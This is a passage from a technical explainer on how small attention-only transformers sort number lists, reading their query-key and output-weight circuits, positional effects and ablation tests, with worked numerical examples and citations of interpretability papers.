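| Attention on 5, 7, 12 | 0.880, 0.119, 0.001 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| Increase in own logit under full attention | 10, 10, 10 | 15, 13, 8 |
| Resulting logits | 8.80, 1.19, 0.01 | 5.00, 4.33, 2.67 |
| QK row above the query | falls | is level |
| OV diagonal | can be level | must fall as the numbers grow |

If the three numbers received equal attention and had equal entries on the OV diagonal, their logits would tie. Filtering therefore needs output weights that favour small numbers, for instance by raising the logit of 5 more than that of 7. Filtering also gets harder when more numbers remain. At the separator of a ten-number list, each candidate gets a tenth of the attention, so any advantage the output weights give to the smaller of two numbers also shrinks to a tenth.

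The published descriptions differ on this point. McDougall's sentence describes selection, since the head attends to one number and copies it. Urdshals and Urdshals also describe selection. Bagiński and Kolly write that their model looks for larger tokens, "giving greater weight to the ones that are closer in the ordering". This is also selection, but in the graded form that a softmax produces, where several numbers get some attention and the nearest gets the most.

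Qi and Zhong describe filtering in two steps. The first is to "use attention as a filter to consider only tokens > t", where t is the number just written, and the second is to output the minimum of what remains by "giving smaller tokens greater logits". Their measured weights only partly fit this description. Among keys larger than t, the smaller ones roughly get more attention, so the head already does some of the selection, and Qi and Zhong describe the OV circuit simply as each token emphasising itself. Their model therefore seems closer to selection than their wording suggests.

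A model can also divide the choice between attention and the parts that follow it. Gatmiry and colleagues suspect that their models that use only the first attention layer do this. At the training length of 16 numbers, an average of about 3.6 keys each get more than 4% of the attention in these models, compared with about 1.5 per layer in the models that need both layers.

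## Reading the query-key weights

A researcher computes the QK circuit from the weights and examines it row by row to find out whether the model's attention selects the next number or only filters out the small ones.

### Computing and plotting the table

The steps below extend the code that Qi and Zhong published for their one-head model, so that they also cover models with layer normalisation.

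1. Make an input vector for every token, once as a query and once as a key, starting from the rows of $W_E$. If the model has positional embeddings, add the one for a chosen output position to the queries and the one for a place in the shuffled list to the keys. If it has layer normalisation, normalise the vectors after this addition.
2. Multiply the queries by $W_Q$ and the keys by $W_K$. Then add the biases $b_Q$ and $b_K$, if there are any. A bias is a learned vector that the model adds whatever the input is.
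3. Take the dot product of every query with every key and divide by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$.
4. Subtract each row's largest entry from the whole row.
5. Plot the result as a heatmap, with queries down the side and keys along the top, both in numerical order.
6. Run the model on real lists and compare its attention weights with the table.

Some of these ingredients turn out not to matter. Let $e_q$ and $e_k$ be the embeddings of the two tokens, and $p$ and $p'$ those of their positions. Without layer normalisation, the query vector is $Q = (e_q + p)W_Q + b_Q$, and its dot product with a key splits into two terms:

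$$Q \cdot (e_k W_K) \;+\; Q \cdot (p' W_K + b_K)$$

The second term is the same for every key token, so step 4 removes it. The key bias therefore never affects attention. Qi and Zhong put every key at the start of the shuffled list, but any other position would have given the same plot. The plot therefore can't show whether the head favours some positions in the list, which takes a separate check. The query's position and $b_Q$ do change the plot, so Qi and Zhong drew one table for each query position.

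Step 4 makes the rows readable side by side. Here are two rows with made-up scores, before and after the subtraction:

| | Key 0 | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 | Key 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 2, before | 3 | 2 | 4 | 19 | 17 | 14 |
| Query 3, before | –31 | –30 | –30 | –28 | –12 | –15 |
| Query 2, after | –16 | –17 | –15 | 0 | –2 | –5 |
| Query 3, after | –19 | –18 | –18 | –16 | 0 | –3 |

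In a heatmap of the first two rows, query 3 would appear to attend to nothing, although key 4 gets nearly all of its attention. After the subtraction, each entry gives a key's attention relative to the top key in its row. An entry of $-2$ means the key gets $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, as much attention as the top key.

Qi and Zhong left out the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ and cut off all values below –99. Their head size is 56, so –99 becomes about –13 after scaling, and a key with that score gets less than two millionths of the top key's attention. Without the cut-off, a few very low entries can take up most of the colour range and hide the small differences to the right of the diagonal, where the sorting happens.

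They also removed the separator and the token that opens the sequence. This makes the plot tidier, but the head can always attend to both tokens, and any attention they get reduces what is left for the numbers. It is safer to keep them in at least one version of the plot. In the models of Gatmiry and colleagues that need both attention layers, the first layer attends more to the separator as the gap grows.

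Ordering the tokens by value, as Gatmiry and colleagues do, helps when comparing with real lists, because shuffled tokens hide the pattern. Qi and Zhong show the attention on the list 0, 1, 2, …, 9, where the next number is always one higher, so this example tests only the entries directly beside the diagonal. A fuller comparison would include lists with large gaps between consecutive values.

In a one-layer model, the table can also be checked exactly against the model's attention weights. A softmax over the scores of all visible tokens, with the position terms put back, should reproduce those weights. If it doesn't, the table lacks a bias, a position term or a normalisation, or it was computed from old weights. Qi and Zhong warn that TransformerLens, at the time they used it, kept copies of matrices such as $W_Q$, so a table computed during training could contain scores from earlier weights.

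### What the rows should look like

In a heatmap, the next-smallest rule appears as a high band just above the diagonal that fades towards the right-hand edge. Other patterns point to other behaviour:

| Scores along a row, from left to right | Behaviour of the head | Fit with the next-smallest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low up to the diagonal, a jump, then a decline | Attends most to the next number | Full |
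| Low up to the diagonal, a jump, then level | Attends equally to all larger numbers | Partial, because the output weights must find the smallest |
| A steady decline with no jump | Attends to the smallest number in view | Only in the separator's row |
| Highest on the diagonal | Attends to the number just written | None |
| Highest at one fixed distance above the query | Misses most other gaps | None |
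| Level throughout | Attends equally to the whole list | None, which suggests another method |

A heatmap can look right and still contain many small reversals, so it helps to count them. With the numbers 0 to 50, there are 20,825 ways to choose a query and two larger keys, and in each case the smaller key should score higher. There are another 22,100 ways to pair a larger key with one that is not larger than the query. A raw count weights all these comparisons equally, but reversals matter most next to the diagonal. The two-head model of Urdshals and Urdshals sorts well even though its scores rise to the right in two rarely used areas far from the diagonal.

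Reversals are harder to avoid when the range is large. Gatmiry and colleagues plotted the first layer's scores for the query 250 against all 512 keys and got a noisy curve, which they attribute to the difficulty of keeping so many numbers in order. In their models that need both layers, the first layer attends most to the correct next number only about 86% of the time at average gaps, compared with 99.5% for the second. A one-layer model can't correct such noise in a later layer.

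### Qi and Zhong's triangle and the gap of six

The table of Qi and Zhong's model for lists without repeats has the expected triangle above the diagonal, with a rough decline to the right, at every query position they show. The model learned this pattern rather than being forced into it by the architecture. The head works with vectors of 56 numbers and the vocabulary has only 17 tokens, so the weights could have produced practically any table of scores.

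The decline goes too far in the nine sorted lists with a gap of six, where the query's own number outscores the correct next one. The gap formula shows how little practice the model got at that gap:

| Gap | Share of all gaps | Does the next number outscore the query's own number? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | yes |
| 2 | 23.8% | yes |
| 3 | 7.3% | yes |
| 4 | 1.8% | yes |
| 5 | 0.33% | yes |
| 6 | 0.033% | no |

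The order is still right for gaps of five, which are ten times as common as gaps of six. Training put little pressure on the model to correct the order for gaps of six. Even giving the correct number a probability of only one half after every such gap would add just 0.0002 to the average loss, which ended at 0.0006.

The model's behaviour confirms the specific weakness that its weights suggest. The input with the highest loss was a permutation of 0, 6, 7, …, 14, one of the nine lists. After the model writes the first 0, it can attend to two 0s, one in the shuffled list and one in the output. If position matters as little as Qi and Zhong found, both 0s score higher than the 6, so the 6 gets less than a third of the attention. This list may be the hardest of the nine because the eight numbers from 7 to 14 also compete with the 6, whereas in the list 0, 1, …, 8, 14, no other number above 8 competes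 with the 14.

An irregularity in the table singles out nine of the 3,003 lists, and the model's worst input is among them. This is better evidence for the account than the triangle, because many patterns look convincing in a heatmap.

### When the band forms

The one-head model of Urdshals and Urdshals shows the same pattern over a wider range, 0 to 50. It reached full accuracy after about 100 steps, when it had trained on about 51,000 lists, a third of the training set.

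*Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* reports that once accuracy peaked, the QK circuit had a band of higher values above the diagonal and a band of lower values below it. A 2025 paper by the same researchers divides this development into three stages and places the expected patterns in the second, after the rapid learning. The banding seems to emerge as the model learns to sort and to become clearer afterwards, so a table from the first hundred steps may suggest that the model sorts worse than it does.

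The circuits kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off. Around step 1,000, the combined rank of the QK and OV matrices fell. A matrix's rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build it. The local learning coefficient, which estimates a model's complexity from how much the weights can vary before the loss rises, also fell slightly.

### Translational symmetry

To put a number on how regular the circuits were, Urdshals and Urdshals defined a measure of translational symmetry. If attention depends only on the difference between two numbers, the score of 7 for query 5 should equal the score of 27 for query 25, and the table should be uniform along every line parallel to the diagonal. For a matrix $W$, the measure sums the following over all entries except those near the edge:

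$$\left|W_{i,j} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(W_{i-1,j+1} + W_{i+1,j-1}\right)\right| \;-\; \left|W_{i,j} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(W_{i-1,j-1} + W_{i+1,j+1}\right)\right|$$

The first part compares an entry with its neighbours across the diagonal direction, and the second compares it with its neighbours along that direction. A striped table has large first parts and small second parts. The sum is then divided by the number of terms and by an average of the matrix. In the one-head model, the result rose through most of training, even after the other measures had settled.

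A reader objected in the comments that the QK circuit combines embeddings and each number has its own embedding, so it was unclear what a difference between two numbers corresponds to. Einar Urdshals replied that only the difference between two numbers should matter for sorting, so the relation between $i$ and $j$ should match the one between $i+1$ and $j+1$. Urdshals conceded that the measure was "somewhat arbitrary" but expected an alternative, such as the standard deviation along lines of constant difference, to give much the same result.

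The objection is right about the untrained model, which has not yet learned any order. But the measure describes the trained table, whose rows and columns follow numerical order, and the training lists give the model a reason to learn the symmetry. With $K$ numbers drawn from $N$, the number of possible lists in which $q$ and $q+g$ are neighbours is

$$\binom{N-g-1}{K-2}$$

This doesn't depend on $q$, so the model gets the same amount of training on a given gap $g$ at every $q$ for which $q+g$ is in the range.

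Still, the next-smallest rule requires only the right order within each row, not symmetry, and each row could have its own slope. Results from the two-head models support this. The model trained without layer normalisation reached about 1.25 on the measure but sorted with only about 90% accuracy, while the model trained without either layer normalisation or weight decay reached about 0.35 and sorted perfectly.

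The measure also doesn't capture the slope of the scores, which separates selection from filtering. In a row that declines in a straight line, every entry equals the average of its neighbours on either side, so only the jump at the diagonal adds to the sum. The made-up scores in the worked example have a slope of 1 above the query and are –20 everywhere else. Their first parts are nonzero only on the four diagonals nearest the jump, where they add up to 41. For a head that gives every larger number the same score of 0, they add up to 40. A high value thus indicates a regular table with a sharp edge, and the slope has to be measured separately.

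### What the table leaves out

If a table of query-key scores uses raw embeddings, layer normalisation can reverse the order of two keys with similar scores. Suppose that for query 3, the table gives key 5 a score of 30 and key 7 a score of 28. If layer normalisation divides key 5 by 1.2 and key 7 by 1.0, the scores become 25 and 28, so key 7 now scores higher. The query's divisor scales the whole row, so it changes the gaps between scores but not their order.

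Elhage and colleagues normalise every embedding beforehand for their one-layer models, but this solves the problem only if the model has no positional embeddings. With positional embeddings, the divisor depends on the token and its position together, so the table no longer splits into a token part and a position part, and every pair of positions needs its own table. Urdshals and Urdshals define their QK circuit as the plain product of the weight matrices, without this normalisation, so two close scores in their heatmaps may be ranked differently when the model runs.

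The method doesn't carry over directly to a second attention layer. The vectors entering that layer already include the first layer's output, so the score can also depend on which tokens the query and key positions attended to in the first layer.

Softmax sets a limit even when the table is exact, because a number's share of the attention depends on what else is in the list. With the scores from the worked example and a slope of 1, the same entry for query 3 and key 7 gives very different shares:

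| Numbers larger than 3 in the list | Attention on 7 |
|---|---|
| 7, 12 | 99.3% |
| 5, 7, 12 | 11.9% |
| 4, 5, 7, 12 | 3.5% |

The table determines the ratio between the attention two keys get. In all three lists, the 7 gets about 150 times as much attention as the 12. The share each key gets depends on the whole list, so any claim about how much attention the next number gets depends on the lists used to measure it.

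The attention shares don't determine the output either. In Qi and Zhong's hardest list, the two 0s together get more attention than the 6, but the model still outputs 6.

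## Reading the output weights, and how they correct misplaced attention

Qi and Zhong's model writes the 6 in its hardest list. It would write a second 0 instead if the output weights copied every number equally strongly and nothing else affected the scores. To explain the 6, we need both the OV circuit and the direct path.

### Computing and checking the table

The OV circuit takes less work than the QK circuit, because the query plays no part in it.

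1. Make an input vector for every token, as for the keys of the QK circuit, with the same treatment of position and layer normalisation.
2. Multiply by $W_V$ and add $b_V$, then multiply by $W_O$ and add $b_O$.
3. Multiply by $W_U$ and add $b_U$. If the model normalises before the unembedding, subtract the mean and apply the learned scale first, but leave out the division, which affects all logits at a position alike.
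4. Subtract each row's mean from the row. This changes no prediction and makes the rows comparable.
5. Plot the result with attended tokens down the side and outputs along the top, both in numerical order.

Each row then holds the logits that the head would produce if it attended to that token alone, which is how Qi and Zhong describe their plot. They kept all the biases in. Written out, the row for a token with embedding $e_t$ is

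$$e_t W_V W_O W_U + c, \qquad c = (b_V W_O + b_O)\,W_U + b_U$$

The vector $c$ is the same for every attended token, and attention weights add up to 1, so $c$ is added to the final logits exactly once. Elhage and colleagues note that biases in attention-only models mostly amount to biases on the logits. Unlike the key bias in the QK circuit, $c$ doesn't cancel, because it can favour one output over another whatever the head attends to. In a heatmap, it appears as a column that is bright or dark all the way down.

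The next-smallest rule predicts a positive diagonal, meaning that attending to a number raises that number's logit. For the head to copy a number reliably, the diagonal entry must also be the highest in its row. If attending to a number raises its own logit by 3 and its neighbour's by 5, the diagonal entry is positive but the output is the neighbour.

The OV circuit for a large vocabulary has too many entries to read one by one, so it has to be summarised. Elhage and colleagues used about 50,000 tokens, which gave each OV circuit 2.5 billion entries, and they counted how many of its eigenvalues were positive. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged.) The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, so positive ones indicate copying on average, but individual tokens can be exceptions. A table with the rows $(-1,\ 2.5)$ and $(-1.5,\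 3)$ has eigenvalues of 0.5 and 1.5, yet attending to its first token lowers that token's own logit. A sorter has so few rows that it is easier to check each one.

Such exceptions occur in trained models. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* examines 151 one-head models that find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. A diagonal entry lies 21.68 above the other entries on average, but it is the highest in its row only for numbers above about 6 or 7. This has little effect on those models' accuracy, because the largest of four random numbers is that small in only about 0.01% of lists. A sorter, however, has to output every number in its list. With ten numbers from 0 to 50, each number appears in about a fifth of the lists, so a row that fails to copy should cause frequent errors unless another part of the model compensates.

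### The diagonal and the stripes beside it

In Qi and Zhong's model for lists without repeats, the largest output weights lie along the main diagonal. This diagonal and the triangle in the QK circuit together give both halves of the rule.

The one-head model of Urdshals and Urdshals had a clear positive diagonal once it reached full accuracy, but the rest of the table looked noisy. Around step 1,000, stripes parallel to the diagonal replaced some of the noise as the rank and the local learning coefficient dropped. The stripes lasted, and Urdshals and Urdshals treat them as marking the model's third and final stage.

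A stripe means that attending to any number $t$ has a similar effect on the output $t+d$, for some fixed distance $d$. *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* speculates that stripes are simpler than the earlier noise and reflect the translational symmetry of the task. The model already sorted perfectly without them, but they may affect its confidence.

The table's limited rank is one possible cause of the stripes. A perfect copying table for 52 tokens, with equal values on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, has a rank of 52. The head passes everything through a vector of 48 numbers, so its OV circuit has a rank of at most 48, even before the later drop. A table of lower rank can't raise each number separately without side effects on others. If it treats all numbers alike, the side effects fall at the same distances from each number, which produces stripes.

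For example, a copying table of rank 17 for 51 numbers on a circle can be built from the slowest waves that fit the circle. Attending to a number then raises its immediate neighbours 83% as much as the number itself, leaves numbers three away unchanged, and lowers those four away by 21% of the number's own increase. These effects are the same on both sides of the diagonal, but in McDougall's two-head model the two sides differ, and the difference affects the output.

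### Three close numbers

In *Mech Interp Challenge: October – Deciphering the Sorted List Model* (2023), McDougall asked solvers to explain the model completely and to find adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to make it fail. When a list contains three close numbers $x < y < z$, the model outputs $y$ after $x$, even though it often attends more to $z$ than to $y$. Such lists look like good candidates for adversarial examples because a head that only copied would output $z$ and skip $y$.

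The cause lies in the entries beside the diagonal of the OV circuit. Attending to a number raises that number a lot, but it also slightly raises the numbers just below it and slightly lowers those just above it:

| Attention on | Effect on the logit of $y$ | Effect on the logit of $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| $y$ | large rise | small fall |
| $z$ | small rise | large rise |

Attention on either $y$ or $z$ therefore supports predicting $y$, while only attention on $z$ supports predicting $z$. A solver named Vlad K noticed the unexpected attention among close numbers and worked out this explanation for why the predictions were still correct. McDougall judged this the best solution in a month with more submissions than any before it.

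Copying heads in language models also have side effects. Elhage and colleagues found that they raise the logit of the attended token and, to a lesser extent, those of similar tokens. The sorter's side effects are unusual because they favor numbers smaller than the attended one, which helps correct misplaced attention. The head mostly ignores $x$ and everything below it, so when it attends to the wrong number, that number is usually too large.

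To see how much misplaced attention the output weights can correct, suppose the head divides its attention between $y$ and $z$, with weights $a_y$ and $a_z$. The logits are

$$\ell_y = a_y\,\text{OV}[y,y] + a_z\,\text{OV}[z,y]$$

$$\ell_z = a_y\,\text{OV}[y,z] + a_z\,\text{OV}[z,z]$$

Subtracting the second from the first shows that $y$ wins when

$$a_y\big(\text{OV}[y,y] - \text{OV}[y,z]\big) \;>\; a_z\big(\text{OV}[z,z] - \text{OV}[z,y]\big)$$

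Each bracket is a margin, the amount by which full attention to one of the numbers favours it over the other. If the two margins are equal, the number with more attention wins. If $y$ has the larger margin, it can win with less attention than the other number.

For an invented example, let $y$ get 0.45 of the attention and $z$ get 0.55. Attending fully to $y$ adds 10 to the logit of $y$ and $-2$ to that of $z$. Attending fully to $z$ adds 3 to $y$ and 10 to $z$. Then

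$$\ell_y = 0.45 \times 10 + 0.55 \times 3 = 6.15$$

$$\ell_z = 0.45 \times (-2) + 0.55 \times 10 = 4.6$$

The model outputs $y$, although $z$ got more attention. With pure copying the logits would be 4.5 and 5.5, and $z$ would win. The two side effects contribute unequally:

| Output weights | Margin of $y$ | Margin of $z$ | $y$ wins while $z$ gets less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure copying | 10 | 10 | 50% |
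| Lowering the number above | 12 | 10 | 54.5% |
| Raising the number below | 10 | 7 | 58.8% |
| Both | 12 | 7 | 63.2% |

With both side effects, $z$ can get up to $12/7$ times as much attention as $y$, which corresponds to an attention score about 0.54 higher. So if the QK circuit's scores for two numbers one apart can each be off by up to $e$, the slope $a$ only has to satisfy $a + 0.54 > 2e$ instead of $a > 2e$.

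The correction does little harm when the head attends to the right number. If $y$ isn't in the list and $z$ gets all the attention, $z$ still leads the number just below it by 7 points, or odds of about 1,100 to 1. A missing number below $y$ can't overtake $z$ either, as long as each row of the OV circuit rises steadily from the left towards the diagonal.

Since the side effects reach only nearby numbers, they can't correct attention that lands far from the right number. The lists that McDougall's model sorts incorrectly contain large jumps, and McDougall attributes the errors to the rarity of such jumps in the training data.

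McDougall's published summary doesn't say how large the side effects are or how often $z$ gets more attention than $y$. It says only that the model might still predict $y$ when $z$ gets slightly more attention. Someone with the weights could check the condition for every close triple, or set the entries beside the diagonal to zero and see whether the model starts skipping numbers.

For the same kind of model, Urdshals and Urdshals assume that the OV diagonal is constant, so that the difference in attention decides the output in their example of a choice between 12 and 15. This simplification works only if the entries beside the diagonal don't favour either number. In the invented example, the diagonal is also constant, with 10 in both rows, but the number with less attention is still the output.

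The model therefore doesn't always predict the number it attends to most, because the output weights also affect the prediction. A test of the next-smallest rule that checks only where the largest attention weight falls will count close triples as failures even when the model sorts them correctly. Gatmiry and colleagues also report correct predictions after misplaced attention, but in models with MLPs, which may choose among several candidates. McDougall's model has no MLPs and relies on fixed output weights. It partly resembles the filtering version of the rule, in which the output weights find the minimum. It doesn't need a diagonal that falls as the numbers grow, but it can favour the smaller number only among close neighbours.

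### What the direct path can add

The current token also affects the logits directly, and this contribution belongs in the same comparison. Write $D = W_E W_U$ for the direct path's table and $x$ for the number just written. In a one-head model, $y$ beats another output $o$ when

$$\sum_t a_t\big(\text{OV}[t,y] - \text{OV}[t,o]\big) + \big(D[x,y] - D[x,o]\big) > 0$$

The sum runs over all visible tokens. If the model has layer normalisation, $D$ must use the raw embeddings, because the direct path bypasses the normalisation at the head's input. Positional embeddings add a term to the direct path.

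In lists without repeats, the next number is always larger than the number just written, $x$. The direct path can therefore lower the scores of $x$ and all smaller numbers without information from the rest of the list. Lowering the score of $x$ would be especially useful, because two copies of $x$ are in the context and may receive some attention. The OV circuit can also raise the score of $x$, since attending to $y$ slightly raises the scores of the numbers just below $y$, which may include $x$.

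The direct path can also favour small gaps. Elhage and colleagues note that a model with no attention layer does best when its table approximates the log-probability of each next token given the current one. For ten numbers from 0 to 50, a gap of 2 after a given number is $41/49$ times as likely as a gap of 1, if both fit in the range. The best logit for $x+2$ is therefore 0.18 lower than for $x+1$. This would help slightly with close triples. At a gap of 20 the difference grows to 4.3, and the head's output would have to outweigh it whenever such a gap occurs.

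A model with attention needn't have the same table. Elhage and colleagues describe the direct path in such a model as filling in what the other parts leave out.

In the maximum-finding models of *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, the direct path's entries have an average size of only 2.54, and replacing every row with the average row barely changes the accuracy that the researchers can prove. The direct path therefore depends very little on the current token. This may not hold for sorting, where knowing the current token rules out many outputs.

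Small direct-path entries can change the result when two numbers are close. On the scale of the invented example, where the diagonal is 10, direct-path entries of the same relative size would be about 1.2. Since $y$ leads $z$ by 1.55, entries of $+1.2$ for $z$ and $-1.2$ for $y$ would reverse the result. The proofs for the maximum-finding models include a check that the direct path can't overwhelm the copied number. A similar check for a sorter would cover every combination of current number, larger number that could come next, and rival output. For the numbers 0 to 50, that makes 63,750 comparisons, which is trivial for a computer. This check assumes full attention on the right number, so close triples still need the complete condition.

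The same condition limits the possible explanations for Qi and Zhong's hardest list. Suppose that after the first 0, the two 0s together get 0.7 of the attention and the 6 gets 0.3. If each number raises only its own logit, by 10 under full attention, then attention adds 7 to the logit for 0 and 3 to the logit for 6. To give the right output, the direct path would have to add over 4 more to the logit for 6 than to the logit for 0.

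Uneven output weights could achieve the same result if the margin of 0 over 6 in row 0 were less than 43% of the margin of 6 over 0 in row 6. Row 0 would still have to favour 0, because the model must output 0 at the separator and the OV circuit applies the same weights there. The direct path avoids this conflict because it can lower the score for 0 after a 0 but not after the separator. Qi and Zhong's analysis covers the QK and OV circuits but not the direct path, so it doesn't show whether uneven output weights or the direct path produces the 6.

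## What position and value embeddings contribute

Positional embeddings are another possible explanation for the 6 in Qi and Zhong's hardest list. The second number of a sorted list without repeats can't be 0, so the positional embedding at the first output position could lower the logit of 0 through the direct path, whatever the list contains.

Write $e$ for a token's embedding, $p$ for a position's embedding and $M$ for $W_Q W_K^T$. Leaving aside biases and layer normalisation, the score of key $k$ at position $j$ for query $q$ at position $i$ is

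$$e_q M e_k^T + p_i M e_k^T + e_q M p_j^T + p_i M p_j^T$$

The first term compares two numbers and is the only one the next-smallest rule needs. The second favours certain numbers at certain stages of the output. The last two favour certain positions in the sequence.

### Why lists without repeats need no positions

Without positional embeddings, the output of a single attention layer depends only on the query token and the number of copies of each visible token. After the model has correctly written $q$, every listed number up to $q$ is visible twice and every larger number is visible once. The extra copies all score low under the next-smallest rule, so the same table of scores works at every step.

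The output position adds nothing to this, since the list and $q$ determine it. It helps only parts of the model without access to the list, such as the direct path. Suppose the model is sorting ten numbers from 0 to 14 and has just written a 4. If the 4 came first, nine of the ten numbers above it are still to come, so the next number is 5 with a probability of 90%. If the 4 came fifth, only five of those ten are still to come, and the probability is 50%. An attention head doesn't need this estimate because it can detect whether the list contains a 5.

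A transformer can sometimes track position without positional embeddings. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) explains that a transformer with neither positional embeddings nor a mask can't tell positions apart, but that a mask alone can restore the order. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that a causally masked transformer without positional embeddings can represent both absolute and relative positions.

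A one-layer sorter can make little use of token order, because its queries and keys come straight from the token embeddings. In a two-layer model, each token in the shuffled half attends only to the tokens before it, so the first layer's output at that token depends on their order, and the second layer's keys may too. Gatmiry and colleagues found that, in the models that use both layers, the second layer's attention scores hardly changed with what the first layer had attended to at the key's position.

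### What trained models do with position

Qi and Zhong report three effects of positional embeddings in their model for lists without repeats.

The position of a key barely changes the QK table. The head therefore has no strong preference for any place in the shuffled list.

The query's position affects the head's scores, which shift towards larger numbers late in the output. Qi and Zhong describe this as a bias picked up from the data. The task makes such a bias easy to learn. When a list contains ten distinct numbers from 0 to 14, the $r$-th smallest must lie between $r-1$ and $r+4$, so only six numbers are possible at each output position.

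Suppose the scores of the larger keys fall by $a$ per unit, and this bias from the query's position adds $b$ per unit. The scores then fall by $a-b$ per unit, so the keys stay in the right order as long as $b < a$. Qi and Zhong found that the table's entries were large enough for the pattern to hold at every query position. The bias may even help at the end of the output, where the largest number competes with two copies of every other number in the list.

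The third effect is on the output. When the head attends to a token, that token's positional embedding contributes the same logits wherever the token is in the list, so it acts like a fixed bias and can't make the answer depend on the list's order.

Qi and Zhong inferred these effects from plots and didn't test them by removing the positional terms. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* reports such a test for models that find the largest of four numbers. The position-dependent attention scores averaged 0.31 in size, while raising a key by 1 raised its score by about 1.24. Setting the position-dependent part to zero changed the average accuracy only from 0.9992 to 0.9993. However, finding a maximum has no output stages, so this result isn't evidence about a bias like the one in Qi and Zhong's sorter.

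Gatmiry and colleagues don't describe how their early models with positional embeddings used each token's attention to itself. The MLPs and the second attention layer could process a token's own information further, so positional embeddings may not have been the only cause of this self-attention.

They also left the embeddings out because models that use them fail on longer lists. For example, the twentieth position always holds the third sorted number when lists have 16 numbers, but it falls in the shuffled half when they have 32. A model trained on the shorter lists that has learned to rely on that position will make mistakes on the longer ones. Positions beyond the thirty-third also have embeddings that were never trained.

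### The separator as a query

The separator has no numerical value, but it has to act as a query smaller than every value in the range. Training, rather than the architecture, produces this behavior by shaping the separator's embedding until the smallest key scores highest and the largest scores lowest.

The separator's row of the QK circuit gets more training than any other. With ten numbers from 0 to 50, the separator is a query in every list, while each number is a query in at most a fifth of them. But the training is uneven along the row, because by the gap formula the smallest number is 19 or more in only 0.5% of lists. Disorder among the row's large keys should therefore rarely cause an error.

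Finding the minimum also seems easier than the rest of sorting. The separator needs one fixed ranking of the numbers, while every other query needs its own. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained two-layer models only to find the minimum, the models came to depend on the second layer at appreciable rates only once the range reached 4,096 numbers, compared with 256 for sorting.

In a model with positional embeddings and fixed-length lists, the separator is always at the same position. Its token and positional embeddings therefore always occur together, and only their sum affects the output, so it makes no sense to ask which one makes the separator attend to the smallest number.

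### Testing for position

The simplest test is to shuffle the unsorted half, keep everything from the separator onward, and compare the logits. In a one-layer model without positional embeddings, they should agree up to rounding error, and a larger difference points to a mistake in the code. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) reports a related measurement for small transformers reading random binary sequences. Across reorderings of the same data, the variance of the predictions was about $4 \times 10^{-16}$ without positional encoding and between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$ with it, which is still small. For a sorter, it is useful to compare the change in the logits with the gap between the correct number's logit and the highest other logit.

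One can also swap the tokens' positional embeddings and leave the tokens in place. In a one-layer model, doing this within the shuffled half of the input is the same as swapping the tokens, because the head sums over pairs of token and position regardless of their order. Swapping the positional embeddings of a shuffled number and a written one, across the separator, is more informative. It shows whether the head treats the two halves differently, which the rule doesn't require.

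A third test removes position from the queries only. The researcher replaces each $p_i$ with the average positional embedding over the output positions before multiplying by $W_Q$, and leaves the keys, the values and the direct path unchanged. If the model still sorts, it doesn't need the bias towards larger numbers. The separator should keep its own positional embedding, since it never appeared with another in training. Position can still reach the output through the direct path, so the term $p_i W_U$ needs a separate ablation.

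The reverse test removes the number from the query. If every query has the same vector, the head ranks the keys identically at every step and keeps attending to the same number, so the next-smallest rule must fail. When Qi and Zhong fixed the query vector for lists with repeats, the model reached 100% accuracy, so it can't have been following the rule.

### How the weights can hold numerical order

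For some tasks, a model can represent the order it has learned along a single direction of the embedding space. In the maximum-finding models of *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, the strongest pattern in the table of attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next, and it gives every query nearly the same preference for larger keys.

A sorter's attention score can't be a product $f(q)\,g(k)$, because every query would then rank the keys by $g$ or in exactly the reverse order. To sort the numbers 3, 5 and 7, the separator must rank them 3, 5, 7, but the query 3 must rank them 5, 7, 3, which is neither the same order nor the reverse.

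Two coordinates per key are enough in principle. Let the score be

$$s(q,k) = \left(q + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)u_k - v_k$$

with the separator counting as 0. For the numbers 1 to 4, take $u = 0, 16, 20, 21$ and $v = 0, 16, 24, 27$:

| Query | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | 0 | –8 | –14 | –16.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 24 | 26 | 25.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 40 | 46 | 46.5 |

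Every row meets both conditions of the rule. But the steps in $u$ shrink fourfold from each number to the next, and so do the score differences between neighbours. If the pattern continued over the numbers 0 to 50, the first step would be about $10^{29}$ times the last, and no softmax could use both. With more dimensions, a head can separate the numbers without such extreme spacing.

The embeddings must also distinguish the numbers from one another, because the output weights have to recover which number the head attended to. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (Hindupur, Fel and Ba, 2026) studies how embeddings encode both order and identity in a model that outputs the largest number so far. The model has no positional encoding, and its query, key and value matrices leave the embeddings unchanged, so the embeddings alone must encode numerical order.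 One direction accounted for 70% of the variation among the embeddings of 1,000 numbers and for nearly all of the variation in attention scores. The remaining variation in the embeddings identified the number.

They confirmed this by replacing one part of a number's embedding with the same part from a larger number. Replacing the remainder changed which number the model output at 92% of the relevant positions and hardly affected which token won the comparison. Replacing the order part made the token win comparisons it should have lost at 40% of the relevant positions, with almost no effect on its identity. The second figure is lower largely because attention is spread out when numbers are close.

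A sorter could divide its embeddings similarly, but nobody has run this experiment on one. Its trained $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can extract an order that is hard to see in the raw embeddings, so the QK circuit is a better place to look for that order. Fitting a line to the embeddings can also mislead. Hindupur and colleagues could predict a number's value almost perfectly from a direction very different from the one the model used to compare numbers.

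### Embedding width

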